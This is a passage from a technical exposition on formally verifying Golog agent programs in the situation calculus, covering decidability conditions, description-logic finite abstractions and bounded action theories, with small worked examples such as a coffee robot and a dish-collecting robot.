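If we want the guarantee for the coffee robot too, we can rewrite it. Two fluents, First(p) and Second(p), replace the list. When two people are waiting, the robot performs select(p, q), which names both the person served and the one who moves up, and when only one is waiting it performs selectLast(p). A request puts Sue in first place if that place is free:

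```
a = request(x) ∧ ¬∃y.First(y)
```

This condition contains a quantifier, which Claßen and colleagues exclude from their definition of local effects but Zarrieß and Claßen allow in theirs. After the rewriting, the list of staff is fixed, so the result no longer covers an employee who joins later.

### Why the labels must converge

With ground actions, every label is a Boolean combination of conditions from the requirement, the program's tests, the preconditions and the effects. The algorithm regresses these conditions through longer and longer sequences of actions. There are infinitely many sequences, but under either restriction on effects, regression produces only finitely many inequivalent formulas.

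In a context-free theory, a ground action sets the same facts to the same values every time. A fact's final value comes from the last action that sets it. If drop(cup) occurs twice, the later occurrence sets everything the earlier one did, so we can delete the earlier one without changing the result. We therefore only need to consider sequences without repetitions, and for three actions there are 16 of these, including the empty one.

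For a local-effect theory, consider what becomes of the lock axiom when the action is lock(d1, k1):

```
[lock(d1, k1)] Locked(x)   ≡   (x = d1 ∧ HaveKey(k1))  ∨  Locked(x)
```

The action can change a single fact, Locked(d1). Since the program contains finitely many ground actions, all of them together can change only finitely many facts. Let m be the number of these facts. Whatever sequence of actions occurs, its net result is to make each fact true, make it false or leave it as it was, which gives at most 3^m possible results. If the actions first bring about a set of changes E and then a set E′, Zarrieß and Claßen compute the net result as

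```
(E \ ¬E′) ∪ E′
```

where ¬E′ contains the opposites of the changes in E′. For example, locking door d1 and losing the key k1, followed by somebody else unlocking the door, comes to {¬HaveKey(k1), ¬Locked(d1)}. Which result a sequence has may depend on conditions such as HaveKey(k1), but these belong to the same finite stock of conditions, so they also have only finitely many regressions.

Suppose there are N inequivalent formulas. Each can be true or false, so a label can distinguish at most 2^N cases. As with the coffee robot, every round of CHECKEG except the last removes at least one case, so for a graph with k nodes it stops after at most k · 2^N + 1 rounds. The argument for CHECKEU is the same, except that each round adds cases.

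The endless row of lamps violates both conditions because the effect of its only action depends on a fluent and the action has no lamp among its arguments. As a result, each regression brings in one more lamp.

### Dropping one restriction at a time

Without the limit on the logic, verification is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary first-order sentence is valid. Zarrieß and Claßen show this with a program that repeats a single action forever, where the action is always possible and changes nothing. Let α be any first-order sentence without fluents. Then "some run eventually reaches a point where α holds" is valid in this program if and only if α is valid. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide validity for all first-order sentences.

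Without the limit on picks, the Turing machine above is a counterexample. Its actions add and delete facts unconditionally and take every cell they affect as an argument, so its theory is both context-free and local-effect. All its conditions can also be written with two variables.

For the limit on effects, a second encoding is necessary. The actions r1, r2 and so on now have no arguments, and the program just chooses among them:

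```
loop:  r1 | r2 | … | rn
```

The preconditions ensure that a rule applies only in the right state and on the right symbol. Since the program can no longer pick the next cell, the successor state axiom has to find it. A rigid predicate Adj(x, y) means that y lies directly to the right of x, and the initial database requires every cell to have such a neighbour:

```
after a rule that moves right    Pos(x)  ≡  ∃y ( Pos(y) ∧ Adj(y, x) )
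after a rule that moves left     Pos(x)  ≡  ∃y ( Pos(y) ∧ Adj(x, y) ) ∧ Visited(x)
```

The new position depends on the fluent Pos and on objects that the action doesn't name. These axioms are therefore neither context-free nor local-effect.

FO2 cannot limit a cell to one right neighbour. In some models c0 has several, and after a move to the right the head is at all of them at once. Zarrieß and Claßen therefore treat all objects at the same distance from c0 as a single cell, and every action reads and writes the whole group together. This works as long as no link leads from the rightmost group visited so far back to an object the head has already visited. A further fluent, Right(x), marks the rightmost group, and a precondition blocks all actions if such a link exists.

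Some models therefore get stuck, but at least one has a proper tape. The machine halts if and only if the program can reach State_H in some model. This means AG ¬State_H is valid exactly if the machine never halts, so again no algorithm can decide validity in every case.

The printed encoding with picks has a gap. It keeps the rigid links, but the head is at only one object at a time. If a model has links from c0 to c1, from c1 to c2 and from c0 to c2, then after reaching c2 the head can move "left" to c0 and skip c1. A machine that should run forever may then read the wrong symbol and halt. The version given earlier avoids this because Next starts empty and the program creates each link, so the theorem still holds.

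Both encodings depend on unlimited memory. A pick inside a loop can supply a new object whenever the tape needs another cell, and a quantifier inside an effect can do the same without a pick. Under all three restrictions, a program can still query infinitely many objects, but it has only finitely many ways to change the facts about them. Bounded action theories instead remove the unlimited memory by limiting how many objects the fluents can hold of at any one time, so they can allow unrestricted picks.

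Restricting actions to local effects does not make verification decidable for every extension of Golog. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022) shows that the problem stays undecidable under this restriction for programs that act on probabilistic beliefs.

### A robot that collects dishes

Claßen and colleagues apply the restricted method to the robot that collects dirty dishes. With two dishes and two rooms, and with each pick of a dish written out as a choice, its program is

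```
loop:
   while ∃x.OnRobot(x) do  ( unload(d1) | unload(d2) );
   πy:{r1, r2}. ( goToRoom(y);
                  while ∃x.DirtyDish(x, y) do  ( load(d1, y) | load(d2, y) ) );
   goToKitchen
```

In parallel, the environment keeps performing actions request(x, y), each of which reports that dish x is dirty in room y. All actions are always possible. The theory leaves out the robot's location and has two axioms, which are both context-free and local-effect:

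```
[a] OnRobot(x)       ≡  (OnRobot(x) ∧ a ≠ unload(x))  ∨  ∃y. a = load(x, y)
[a] DirtyDish(x, y)  ≡  (DirtyDish(x, y) ∧ a ≠ load(x, y))  ∨  a = request(x, y)
```

The requirement is that no dish stays dirty forever:

```
¬∃x∃y. ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩ G DirtyDish(x, y)
```

CHECKEG looks for runs on which dish x is always dirty in room y. The graph needs one node for the robot in the kitchen and one for each room, and all three start with the label DirtyDish(x, y). At the kitchen node, the edges contribute these formulas to the pre-image:

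```
request(d1, r1)    (x = d1 ∧ y = r1) ∨ DirtyDish(x, y)
                   … and likewise for the other three requests
unload(d1)         (∃x.OnRobot(x)) ∧ DirtyDish(x, y)
                   … and likewise for d2
goToRoom(r1)       (¬∃x.OnRobot(x)) ∧ DirtyDish(x, y)
                   … and likewise for r2
```

The formulas for unloading and leaving the kitchen imply DirtyDish(x, y), so they add nothing to the disjunction. Let Listed(x, y) mean that x is d1 or d2 and y is r1 or r2. The pre-image is DirtyDish(x, y) ∨ Listed(x, y). The other two nodes have the same pre-image, since loading a dish and returning to the kitchen add nothing either. The algorithm conjoins this pre-image with the old label and gets DirtyDish(x, y) again, so the labels have converged after one round.

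The theoretical bound on the number of rounds is much larger. The actions can change four facts about dirty dishes and two about the robot's load, so each condition has up to 3^6 = 729 regressed versions. With four conditions and three nodes, the bound has 879 digits. The theorem guarantees that the computation ends but gives no useful estimate of when.

The result means that a dish can stay dirty forever if and only if it is dirty at the start. If all dishes are clean according to the initial database, the requirement is valid.

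This result is almost useless as a check of the robot. G DirtyDish(x, y) requires DirtyDish(x, y) to hold throughout the run, including in the initial situation. If every dish is clean at the start, no run satisfies the formula, however long a dish stays dirty later. Claßen and colleagues attribute the result to the possibility that the robot never visits the room in question. Such runs exist, but the request edges alone determine the labels. The computation would return the same answer for a robot that never leaves the kitchen.

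The requirement should be that no dish becomes dirty and then stays dirty forever. Runs that satisfy F G DirtyDish(x, y) violate it. We can find them as for the coffee robot's service property, this time starting the backward search from DirtyDish(x, y) at every node. The first round weakens each label to DirtyDish(x, y) ∨ Listed(x, y), and the second changes nothing.

So for every listed dish and room there is a run that violates the requirement, whatever the initial state. In the simplest one, the environment repeats request(d1, r1) forever and the robot never gets to act. The coffee robot avoided this because its queue filled up, but nothing limits the number of requests here.

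A fairness assumption that the robot acts again and again excludes this run but leaves others. Besides going to the same room every time, the robot can get stuck inside a room. If only d1 is dirty in r1, the loop there continues until no dirty dish is left, but the pick may choose d2 each time, because load(d2, r1) is always possible. Two preconditions rule this out:

```
Poss(load(x, y))  ≡  DirtyDish(x, y)
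Poss(unload(x))   ≡  OnRobot(x)
```

Restricting the picks to finitely many objects changes the program as well as the proof. The test ∃x.OnRobot(x) covers all objects, but the robot can unload only d1 and d2. If the initial database doesn't exclude a third dish on the robot, there is a model in which the first loop never ends. The original program could have unloaded that dish, because its pick ranges over all objects. With restricted picks, the initial database therefore has to state that the robot starts out empty.

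To verify the robot under a fairness assumption, we need a formula that combines several temporal operators under one quantifier over runs. The convergence theorems don't cover such formulas because they concern procedures that handle one operator at a time. Zarrieß and Claßen prove that CTL* properties are also decidable for ground programs over local-effect theories in C2 by replacing the infinite transition system with a finite one.

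## Building a finite model from description logic

The fixpoint method works backwards from the requirement through the program, while a second method starts from the program. The verifier constructs a finite transition system that satisfies the same temporal formulas as the program's infinite one, replaces its first-order conditions with true-or-false symbols, and passes the result to an ordinary model checker. Model checkers accept all CTL* formulas, so this method also handles fairness assumptions.

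### Facts and requirements in description logic

The method grew out of research on description logics, decidable languages for stating facts about objects. They have concepts, which are properties of single objects, and roles, which relate two objects. The description logic ALCO builds complex concepts from simple ones:

```
Dish ⊓ Dirty          dirty dishes
¬Dirty                things that are not dirty
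∃carries.Dirty        things that carry something dirty
∃carries.⊤            things that carry anything at all
∀carries.Dish         things that carry nothing except dishes
{cup}                 the cup and nothing else
```

An assertion applies a concept or a role to named individuals:

```
Dirty(cup)
carries(robot, cup)
(∃carries.Dirty)(robot)
```

The first two assertions entail the third. The third alone does not entail that the robot carries the cup, since the dirty thing may be an object without a name. A finite set of assertions, called an ABox, describes the initial state and may leave any number of facts unspecified. A TBox contains general statements, such as ∃carries.⊤ ⊑ Charged, which means that anything that carries something is charged.

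An action adds or removes simple facts about named individuals, possibly under conditions, and changes nothing else. Two actions are enough for an example:

```
load      makes carries(robot, cup) true;    always possible
unload    makes carries(robot, cup) false;   possible only if carries(robot, cup)
```

Requirements are LTL formulas with assertions in place of atomic propositions. The formula GF ¬(∃carries.⊤)(robot) means that the robot is empty-handed infinitely often. Temporal operators cannot occur inside a concept, so a formula cannot refer to the same unnamed dish at different moments.

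### From automata to programs

Baader, Liu and ul Mehdi took the first step in 2010. According to *Verification of Golog Programs over Description Logic Actions* (Baader and Zarrieß, 2013), the three analysed a Büchi automaton that stands in for the program. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads an infinite sequence of actions. It accepts the sequence if it can pass through a marked state infinitely often. The three proved that an algorithm can decide whether all accepted sequences satisfy an LTL formula over assertions. If the automaton accepts every sequence the program can perform, a positive answer also holds for the program.

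A negative answer doesn't carry over, because the automaton has no tests. Consider this program:

```
loop:  if (∃carries.⊤)(robot) then unload else load
```

The simplest automaton that covers every run of the program accepts every sequence of the two actions, including load repeated forever, during which the robot is never empty-handed again. The verifier then reports a violation that cannot occur in any run of the program. The programmer could design a tighter automaton, but would have to prove that the new one still covers every run.

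Baader and Zarrieß closed this gap by verifying Golog programs directly. Their programs have actions, tests, sequences, choices, iteration and interleaving, but no pick operator. A test is a Boolean combination of assertions. The test and the action that follows it form a single step, so no other process can act between them.

If a program contains no picks, only finitely many programs can remain to be executed as it runs. Their number is polynomial in the program's length unless the program contains interleaving, in which case the number can be exponential. For example, when n single actions run in parallel, any subset of them may still be left to do, which gives 2ⁿ remaining programs.

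### Why the current facts are not enough

There are finitely many remaining programs but infinitely many worlds. An obvious way to group the worlds is by the truth values of the assertions that appear in the program or the requirement. For the loop above, these assertions are carries(robot, cup) and (∃carries.⊤)(robot).

This grouping is too coarse. Suppose the robot carries only the cup in one world, and the cup and a plate that has no name in the theory in another. Both assertions are true in both worlds. After unload, the robot is empty-handed in the first world but not in the second. The same action takes two worlds from one group into different groups, so the groups cannot serve as states of a transition system.

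Baader and Zarrieß therefore use finer groups, which they call dynamic types. Two worlds have the same dynamic type if they agree on every relevant assertion now and would still agree after any combination of changes the actions can make. This information is finite because ground actions over named individuals can change only finitely many facts.

### A complete example with nine states

The loop is small enough that the whole construction can be done by hand. This version follows Zarrieß and Claßen, who keep the type of the initial world fixed and record the effects of the actions separately.

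**Collect the relevant formulas.** These are the tests, the preconditions, the conditions on effects, the facts that an action can delete, and the formulas in the requirement, together with their negations. The loop has two:

```
Cup    carries(robot, cup)
Any    (∃carries.⊤)(robot)
```

The actions can change only whether the robot carries the cup, so any history has one of three net effects: it leaves this fact as it was ("none"), makes it true ("+cup") or makes it false ("−cup").

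**Regress each formula through each effect.** For a set E of effects, every occurrence of a fluent F(v) becomes

```
( F(v)  ∧  v ≠ c  for every ¬F(c) in E )   ∨   v = c  for some F(c) in E
```

The result is a condition on the initial world:

| Formula | none | +cup | −cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Cup | true | false |
| Any | Any | true | the robot carries something other than the cup |

**Find the types.** A type settles whether each of the six entries is true. That gives 2⁶ = 64 candidates, but most of them are contradictory. Three entries have a fixed value, and Any is true exactly if the robot carries the cup or something else. Four types remain:

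| Type | The robot initially carries | Cup | Any | Any after −cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | false | false | false |
| 2 | only the cup | true | true | false |
| 3 | only other things | false | true | true |
| 4 | the cup and other things | true | true | true |

Types 2 and 4 are the two worlds that the coarse grouping did not distinguish, and they differ only in the last column. In general, the verifier uses a reasoner for the underlying logic to check whether each candidate is consistent with the initial database. For instance, if the database contains ¬carries(robot, cup), types 1 and 3 remain.

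**Compute the reachable states.** A state consists of a type, a net effect and a remaining program. Here the remaining program is always the loop itself, so within each type only the net effect varies:

```
type 1    none  –load→    +cup  –unload→  −cup  –load→    +cup  …
type 2    none  –unload→  −cup  –load→    +cup  –unload→  −cup  …
type 3    none  (stuck)
type 4    none  –unload→  −cup  (stuck)
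```

This makes nine states, not counting the special failure action that extends a run that gets stuck. In type 3 the test sends the robot to unload a cup, but it has none. In type 4 the same happens one step later.

Model checking now shows that GF ¬Any holds in types 1 and 2 and fails in types 3 and 4. The requirement is therefore valid if and only if the initial database entails that the robot carries nothing except possibly the cup. In description logic this is the single assertion (∀carries.{cup})(robot). The programmer can see from the failing types which fact to add, if it is true of the real robot.

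The finite system could be smaller. In type 1, the states "none" and "−cup" both describe an empty-handed robot with the same program, and merging them would not change any answer.

### Why type, effects and program determine everything

A relevant formula holds after a history with net effect E exactly if its regression through E holds in the initial world. The type records the truth value of every such regression, so the type and E together determine which relevant formulas hold after the history.

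These formulas include every test and precondition, so they determine which actions the remaining program can perform. They also include the conditions on effects, so they determine what each action changes. The verifier combines these changes with E using the rule for net effects from the previous section. The type stays the same because it describes the initial world, which no action can alter.

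If two configurations have the same type, net effect and remaining program, each can match every step of the other, and the resulting configurations again agree in all three. Zarrieß and Claßen prove that this relation is a bisimulation and that a CTL* formula over the relevant formulas therefore has the same truth value in the infinite and finite systems.

In Baader and Zarrieß's method for LTL, the verifier finishes the check by translating the negated requirement into a Büchi automaton and running it in parallel with the finite system. A violation exists if the combined system can reach a marked state and later return to it.

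### Moving to C2 and CTL*

In 2014, Zarrieß and Claßen adapted the construction to the situation calculus. Their conditions are sentences of C2, which covers both ALC (the description logic without concepts such as {cup}) and the two-variable logic that guaranteed convergence for the fixpoint method. Local-effect successor state axioms define the effects of actions, and the conditions in these axioms may quantify over all objects. Programs still contain only ground actions.

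Zarrieß and Claßen's first result concerned LTL and allowed actions with at most two arguments. In a second paper that year, they extended it to CTL* and removed the limit on arguments, which allows actions such as move(x, y, z) from the blocks world.

LTL is already enough to check a meaningful requirement for the robot that collects dishes. The previous section left it with runs on which it visits the same room every time. Let WentR1 be a fluent without arguments that is true exactly when the last action was goToRoom(r1). For dish d1 and room r1, the requirement under a fairness assumption is

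```
GF WentR1  ⊃  G( DirtyDish(d1, r1)  ⊃  F ¬DirtyDish(d1, r1) )
```

Since the requests can only concern two dishes and two rooms, four formulas of this kind cover all of them.

The formula is valid whatever the initial database contains. To keep entering r1, the robot has to keep leaving it, and its program lets it leave only when no dirty dishes remain there.

However, the formula is also trivially true of runs in which new dirty dishes keep the robot in r1 forever, because GF WentR1 is false in those runs. Separately checking whether every visit to a room ends would reveal them.

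### The cost of the construction

The numbers of types and effects grow quickly. With two dishes and two rooms, the robot's actions have 3⁶ = 729 possible net effects, as before. If we leave out WentR1, nine formulas are relevant: three tests and the six facts that an action can delete. A type therefore fixes the truth values of 9 × 729 = 6,561 regressed formulas, and each candidate type requires a consistency check on all of them together.

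A complete initial database makes the finite system much smaller. If it specifies that nothing is dirty and the robot carries nothing, there is only one type. With three remaining programs and 729 net effects, the system has at most 3 × 729 = 2,187 states. But with ten dishes and ten rooms, the actions can change 110 facts, and the number of net effects rises to about 3 × 10⁵².

Zarrieß and Claßen show that, for theories in C2, deciding whether a CTL* formula holds in at least one initial world takes at most nondeterministic doubly exponential time (2-NEXPTIME). The set of formulas to check is exponentially large, and checking consistency in C2 takes nondeterministic exponential time, meaning exponential time for an algorithm that may guess. Model checking does not raise this bound.

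The description logic version has somewhat lower complexity. Baader and Zarrieß show that testing a candidate type takes exponential space if the TBox is empty or contains only acyclic definitions, and doubly exponential time if it contains arbitrary inclusions.

Verifying CTL* properties of programs over description logic actions is 2EXPTIME-complete for ALCO, so no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case. Adding either counting or inverse roles, such as "is carried by", does not change this complexity. Adding both makes the problem complete for co-N2EXPTIME, the class of problems whose complements can be solved in nondeterministic doubly exponential time.

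### Effects on objects that the program cannot name

All these results assume that actions change only facts about named objects. The bomb from the previous section breaks this restriction because it kills everyone nearby. It isn't context-free either if people can move.

In 2016, Zarrieß and Claßen found that the number of affected objects is not what makes verification undecidable. What matters is how the fluents depend on one another. They split the condition for an effect into two parts. The effect descriptor determines which objects the action affects, and the context condition determines whether it has the effect at all. A version of the bomb domain shows the difference:

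```
explode(b)        makes Dead(x) true for every x with Close(x, b)
approach(p, b)    makes Close(p, b) true if p is alive
leave(p, b)       makes Close(p, b) false if p is alive
```

The descriptor for Dead contains the fluent Close, so the dependency graph has an edge from Dead to Close. Whether Ann can approach the bomb depends on whether she is dead, but this is a context condition, so it adds no edge. The graph has no cycle, so the theory is called acyclic.

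To see why the construction still works, suppose the program contains only explode(b1), approach(ann, b1) and leave(ann, b1). For Close, a single fact can change, which gives three net effects as before. Regressing the descriptor Close(x, b1) through them gives the people whom an explosion can kill, in terms of the initial world:

```
Ann has not moved       Close(x, b1)
Ann has approached      Close(x, b1) ∨ x = ann
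Ann has left            Close(x, b1) ∧ x ≠ ann
```

An explosion may kill any number of people who have no names in the program, but it always has one of these three effects. The verifier records the effect as a pair, in this case "Dead becomes true" and one of the formulas, instead of the single fact it recorded previously.

In a larger acyclic theory, the verifier works through the graph from the bottom up. Fluents that depend on nothing have finitely many effects, so the fluents that depend on them have finitely many too, and so on. The number of effects can grow exponentially or faster from one level to the next, because at each level the verifier has to consider all sets of effects from the levels below.

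Every context-free theory and every local-effect theory is acyclic. Theories that mix the two kinds of axiom are also acyclic. One example combines goTo(kitchen) with the lock axiom, a mix the convergence theorems did not cover.

Zarrieß and Claßen show with a counter what goes wrong if there is a cycle. The counting quantifiers of C2 can describe an endless chain of objects that starts at 0, in which each object has exactly one successor. A fluent C holds of one object in the chain, and the distance of that object from 0 is the value of the counter. The action that adds one makes C true of x under this condition:

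```
∃y ( C(y) ∧ Adj(y, x) )
```

C occurs in its own descriptor, so the graph has an edge from C to itself. Each further addition moves C to another object, and regression keeps producing new formulas. A program with two such counters can simulate a two-counter machine, which is as powerful as a Turing machine. Verification is therefore undecidable even though every action is ground.

The quantifier is essential to this encoding. If no effect descriptor contains a quantifier, verification is decidable even with cycles, and Zarrieß and Claßen call such theories flat. Consider an action that moves everything on shelf A to shelf B and everything on B to A:

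```
swap    makes OnA(x) true for every x with OnB(x), and false for the rest
        makes OnB(x) true for every x with OnA(x), and false for the rest
```

Each fluent depends on the other, so the theory is not acyclic. But however often the shelves swap, "x is on A" regresses to either "x was on A" or "x was on B". In general, regression through quantifier-free descriptors introduces no new variables, so it can only recombine the finitely many atomic formulas built from the fluents, two variables and the constants in the program.

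Neither class contains the other, because acyclic theories may use quantifiers in their descriptors and flat theories may have cycles. The endless row of lamps from the section on working backwards belongs to neither class. It isn't acyclic, because whether a lamp goes off depends on whether its neighbour is off. It isn't flat either, because C2 has no function for "the next lamp", so that condition needs a quantifier.

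The results on the finite construction so far compare as follows:

| Work | Actions | Programs | Properties | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baader, Liu and ul Mehdi, 2010 | description logic | Büchi automaton | LTL over assertions | decidable |
| Baader and Zarrieß, 2013 | description logic | ground Golog with tests | LTL over assertions | 2EXPTIME, or EXPSPACE without general inclusions |
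| Zarrieß and Claßen, 2014 | local-effect, C2 | ground Golog with tests | LTL over C2 | 2-NEXPTIME |
| Zarrieß and Claßen, 2014 | local-effect, C2 | ground Golog with tests | CTL* over C2 | 2-NEXPTIME |
| Zarrieß and Claßen, 2016 | acyclic or flat, C2 | ground Golog with tests | CTL* over C2 | decidable |

The last line does not require a limit on how many objects a fluent holds for. A program can check whether a theory is acyclic or flat by inspecting its axioms.

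### General statements that must hold in every situation

Many domains already have an ontology, a TBox that describes their general laws. *On the Undecidability of the Situation Calculus Extended with Description Logic Ontologies* (Calvanese, De Giacomo and Soutchanski, 2015) proves that adding such a TBox to an action theory and requiring it to hold in every situation makes even satisfiability (whether the axioms have a model) undecidable. The result holds for the simplest description logics and action theories, even without a program or temporal formula.

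This may seem to contradict the decidability results, which also combine actions with description logic. A small example shows where the extra power comes from. Let near be a role that never changes, and let mark(x) be an action that is always possible and makes Marked(x) true. Nothing is marked at the start. Now require this inclusion in every situation:

```
∃near.∃near.Marked  ⊑  ∃near.Marked
```

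If y is the only marked object, the inclusion means that everything two steps from y along near is also one step from y. Since the action can mark any object first, this must be true for every y, so near must be transitive. No formula with two variables can express transitivity, but here the action's argument serves as a third variable.

The programs in this section cannot use this. With ground actions, they can mark only the objects on a finite list, so the inclusion would concern only paths to those objects. The theories of Zarrieß and Claßen also apply the general statements in the initial database only to the initial state. The requirement that such a statement φ stays true is then AG φ, which is checked on the finite system like any other requirement.

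Baader and Zarrieß allow a TBox that holds throughout, but they require that whenever an action is applicable in a world that satisfies the TBox, the resulting world satisfies it too. Suppose the TBox contains ∃carries.⊤ ⊑ Charged, and an action drain makes Charged(robot) false. If the robot is carrying something, executing drain violates the TBox. Adding an effect that makes the robot drop the cup would not be enough, because the robot may also be carrying unnamed objects. The precondition ¬(∃carries.⊤)(robot) solves this by allowing drain only when the robot is carrying nothing.

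## Allowing unlimited objects but few at a time

The methods that guarantee an answer have so far required a fixed list of objects for the program to act on, but bounded action theories do not. Any number of people may order coffee during a run, but only a few can be in the queue at once, and this limit is enough to make verification decidable.

De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi introduced these theories in 2012, in *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories and Decidable Verification*. An action theory D has the bound b if every fluent holds of at most b tuples of objects in every situation that possible actions can bring about:

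```
D ⊨ ∀s. Executable(s) ⊃ ( |{x : F(x, s)}| ≤ b   for every fluent F )
```

The bound applies to each situation, not to the whole run. In the warehouse from the section on temporal formulas, the k storage locations and the dock each hold at most one item, so At holds of at most k + 1 pairs in any situation. Because items keep arriving and leaving, an endless run may still involve infinitely many of them.

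The published definition requires fewer than b tuples, but in their 2016 journal article De Giacomo and colleagues give the warehouse the bound k + 1, which is correct only if the definition allows at most b. An "at most" bound should therefore be increased by one before it is used in their formulas.

The coffee robot fits the definition once two relations replace the list in its queue:

```
First(x, do(a, s))   ≡   (a = requestCoffee(x) ∧ ¬∃y.First(y, s))
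                       ∨ ((∃p. a = selectRequest(p)) ∧ Second(x, s))
                       ∨ (First(x, s) ∧ ¬∃p. a = selectRequest(p))

Second(x, do(a, s))  ≡   (a = requestCoffee(x) ∧ ∃y.First(y, s))
                       ∨ (Second(x, s) ∧ ¬∃p. a = selectRequest(p))
```

A request is possible only while nobody is second, so each relation holds of at most one person and the bound is 1. A selection moves up whoever is second, even though that person is not an argument of the action. A local-effect theory would need the action select(p, q) for this, but a bounded theory does not restrict the form of the effects.

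### Where a bound comes from

Many relations have a limited capacity. A plane has a fixed number of seats, and a car park has a fixed number of spaces. If the preconditions reflect these limits, the theory is already bounded.

Where the axioms contain no limit, the programmer can add one to the precondition Φ of each action as a guard:

```
Poss(a(x), s)  ≡  Φ(x, s) ∧ R[ the bound b holds in do(a(x), s) ]
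```

Regression turns the guard into a condition on the situation before the action. For a camera with room for b photos, the guard allows a new photo only while the camera stores fewer than b. If the initial state is within the bound, every situation the guarded actions can reach is also within it.

A guard restricts which actions are possible, so the real system must have the same restriction. A camera refuses to take a photo when its memory is full, and a robot can refuse requests. But the robot that collects dishes cannot stop anyone from leaving an eleventh dirty plate in a room, and if somebody does, a proof that assumes at most ten no longer applies. Guards can also leave the system stuck, for instance if nothing ever deletes a photo. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore recommend that every theory include actions that remove tuples from its fluents.

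A fluent also stays small if every action deletes at least as many of its facts as it adds. A blocks world with separate fluents OnTable(x) and On(x, y) lacks this property, since moving a block to the table adds a fact to OnTable and deletes none. If the table is treated as another place, each action move(x, y) replaces one fact about x with another. The deleted facts must have been true, but the printed condition only compares how many tuples an axiom adds and deletes, so it allows an axiom to "delete" facts that never held. In the blocks world, a precondition that x is already on something prevents this.

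Finally, facts can expire. A fading fluent F has ℓ + 1 levels, and F(x) holds if x is on any of them:

```
x is on level ℓ after a    if a adds F(x)
x is on level i after a    if x was on level i + 1 and a neither adds nor deletes F(x)
```

A new fact enters at the top level and drops one level with each action, so the (ℓ + 1)th action after its arrival removes it. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a program that must ping a host repeatedly to keep treating it as online. Special actions can refresh a fact by returning it to the top level, or make the agent forget it at once.

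The theory must also limit how many facts a single action adds, but the printed axiom counts the facts that any action could add. For a vacuum cleaner that can clean any of infinitely many rooms, this count is infinite, so no room would ever become clean. The worked example for the vacuum cleaner correctly counts only the facts that the current action adds.

A fading fluent describes what the agent remembers, which may differ from the state of the world. It suits information that the agent can renew. If coffee requests faded, even an unlimited queue would become bounded. But ℓ + 1 requests from other people would then erase Sue's, and the service property would be false.

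### What is decidable, and at what cost

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide whether any given bounded theory entails any given closed formula of the warehouse logic. The theorem assumes infinitely many objects, finitely many kinds of action and no functions besides constants. The initial database may leave some facts unspecified as long as the theory remains bounded.

The conditions may use all of first-order logic, whereas the earlier methods were limited to a fragment such as C2. Those methods check whether the axioms entail a condition, which no algorithm can decide for first-order logic in general. Here the verifier evaluates the condition in a single state, where it has a complete, finite list of the tuples in each fluent. Quantifiers still range over infinitely many objects, but those that occur in no fluent and have no name in the theory are all alike, so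 the verifier can treat them together.

If the initial database leaves some facts unknown, the verifier lists the possible initial states and checks each one. There are finitely many up to renaming of objects, because the bound applies to these states too. For example, if the programmer knows only that the coffee robot starts with empty hands and that its queue is not full, the list has two entries, one with nobody waiting and one with a single person waiting.

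With a complete initial database, verification takes time exponential in b. This assumes that the largest number of objects in any state dominates the size of the rest of the input, and that each fluent has at most a constant number of arguments. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can avoid exponential time in the worst case. The lower-bound proof encodes an alternating Turing machine with a tape of polynomial length. Some states of such a machine accept if at least one next step leads to acceptance, and others accept only if all next steps do. The operators ⟨−⟩ and [−] express these two conditions.

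### Testing a proposed bound

A programmer may suspect that a theory is bounded without seeing why. Let Nb be the condition that every fluent respects the bound b after any possible next action. If the initial state respects the bound, the theory is bounded by b exactly when AG Nb holds. But the decision procedure works only for bounded theories, so using it to check AG Nb would assume what the check is meant to establish.

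De Giacomo and colleagues solve this by checking the formula on a modified copy of the theory, in which no action is possible once Nb is false. This restriction makes the copy bounded. The copy behaves exactly like the original up to the first violation, so AG Nb holds in both or in neither.

The test requires an initial state that respects the bound, and no algorithm can decide whether it does for every first-order database. The test also requires a particular b. Trying larger values in turn finds a bound if there is one, but for a coffee robot with an unlimited queue the search never ends, because b + 1 people can always request coffee. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a bound exists, because it could be used to decide whether a Turing machine uses only finitely many cells. That would solve the halting problem, since a machine confined to finitely many cells either halts or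 eventually repeats a configuration.

### Why programs needed a new semantics

The theorem about bounded theories covers all executable sequences of actions, but a program allows only some of them. The verifier therefore has to track the part of the program still to be executed as well as the fluents.

Under the usual semantics, this makes the set infinite again. When the robot picks Sue, her name replaces p in the remaining program, so each possible customer produces a different program. Merging states that differ only in the names of objects does not immediately help, because a program is a structured term and not an object.

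In a 2016 paper on ConGolog programs, De Giacomo and colleagues keep the picked values out of the program. They give every pick operator its own variable and store the current values in a separate list, the environment. (This has nothing to do with the office environment that sends requests.) A configuration now has three parts: the remaining program, the environment and the situation. The two rules that change most are these, where v is the environment and a[v] is the action a with its variables replaced by their values:

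```
from (a, v, s)       to (nil, v, do(a[v], s))    when Poss(a[v], s)

from (πx.δ, v, s)    to any configuration that (δ, v′, s) can step to,
                     where v′ is v with some object d as the value of x
```

For the coffee robot, the two semantics compare as follows:

| Last action | Remaining program, usual semantics | Remaining program, new semantics | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| selectRequest(sue) | pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(sue); δcoffee | pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(p); δcoffee | sue |
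| pickupCoffee | bringCoffee(sue); δcoffee | bringCoffee(p); δcoffee | sue |
| bringCoffee(sue) | δcoffee | δcoffee | sue |
| selectRequest(joe) | pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(joe); δcoffee | pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(p); δcoffee | joe |

The new column contains only three different programs, no matter how many people the robot serves. These match the three nodes of the characteristic graph, which also leaves p free.

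In general, the number of possible remaining programs is linear in the length of the original program if it contains no concurrency, and exponential otherwise. The environment adds one value for each pick variable, so its size is fixed too. The old and new semantics produce bisimilar transition systems, so every mu-calculus formula has the same truth value under both.

The set is finite only because two ConGolog constructs, general recursion and concurrent iteration, are missing. General recursion needs a stack of unfinished calls that can grow without limit, although loops can still express recursion in which the call comes last. Concurrent iteration can start any number of copies of a process, for example one for every incoming request. Both need unlimited memory even if the program handles no data. A programmer can often replace concurrent iteration with a fixed number of workers that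 share a queue, although running them concurrently adds exponential complexity.

With these exclusions, verification is decidable for every ConGolog program over a bounded theory and every mu-calculus formula whose basic conditions are closed sentences. De Giacomo and colleagues give no complexity bound for programs.

### Merging states that differ only in names

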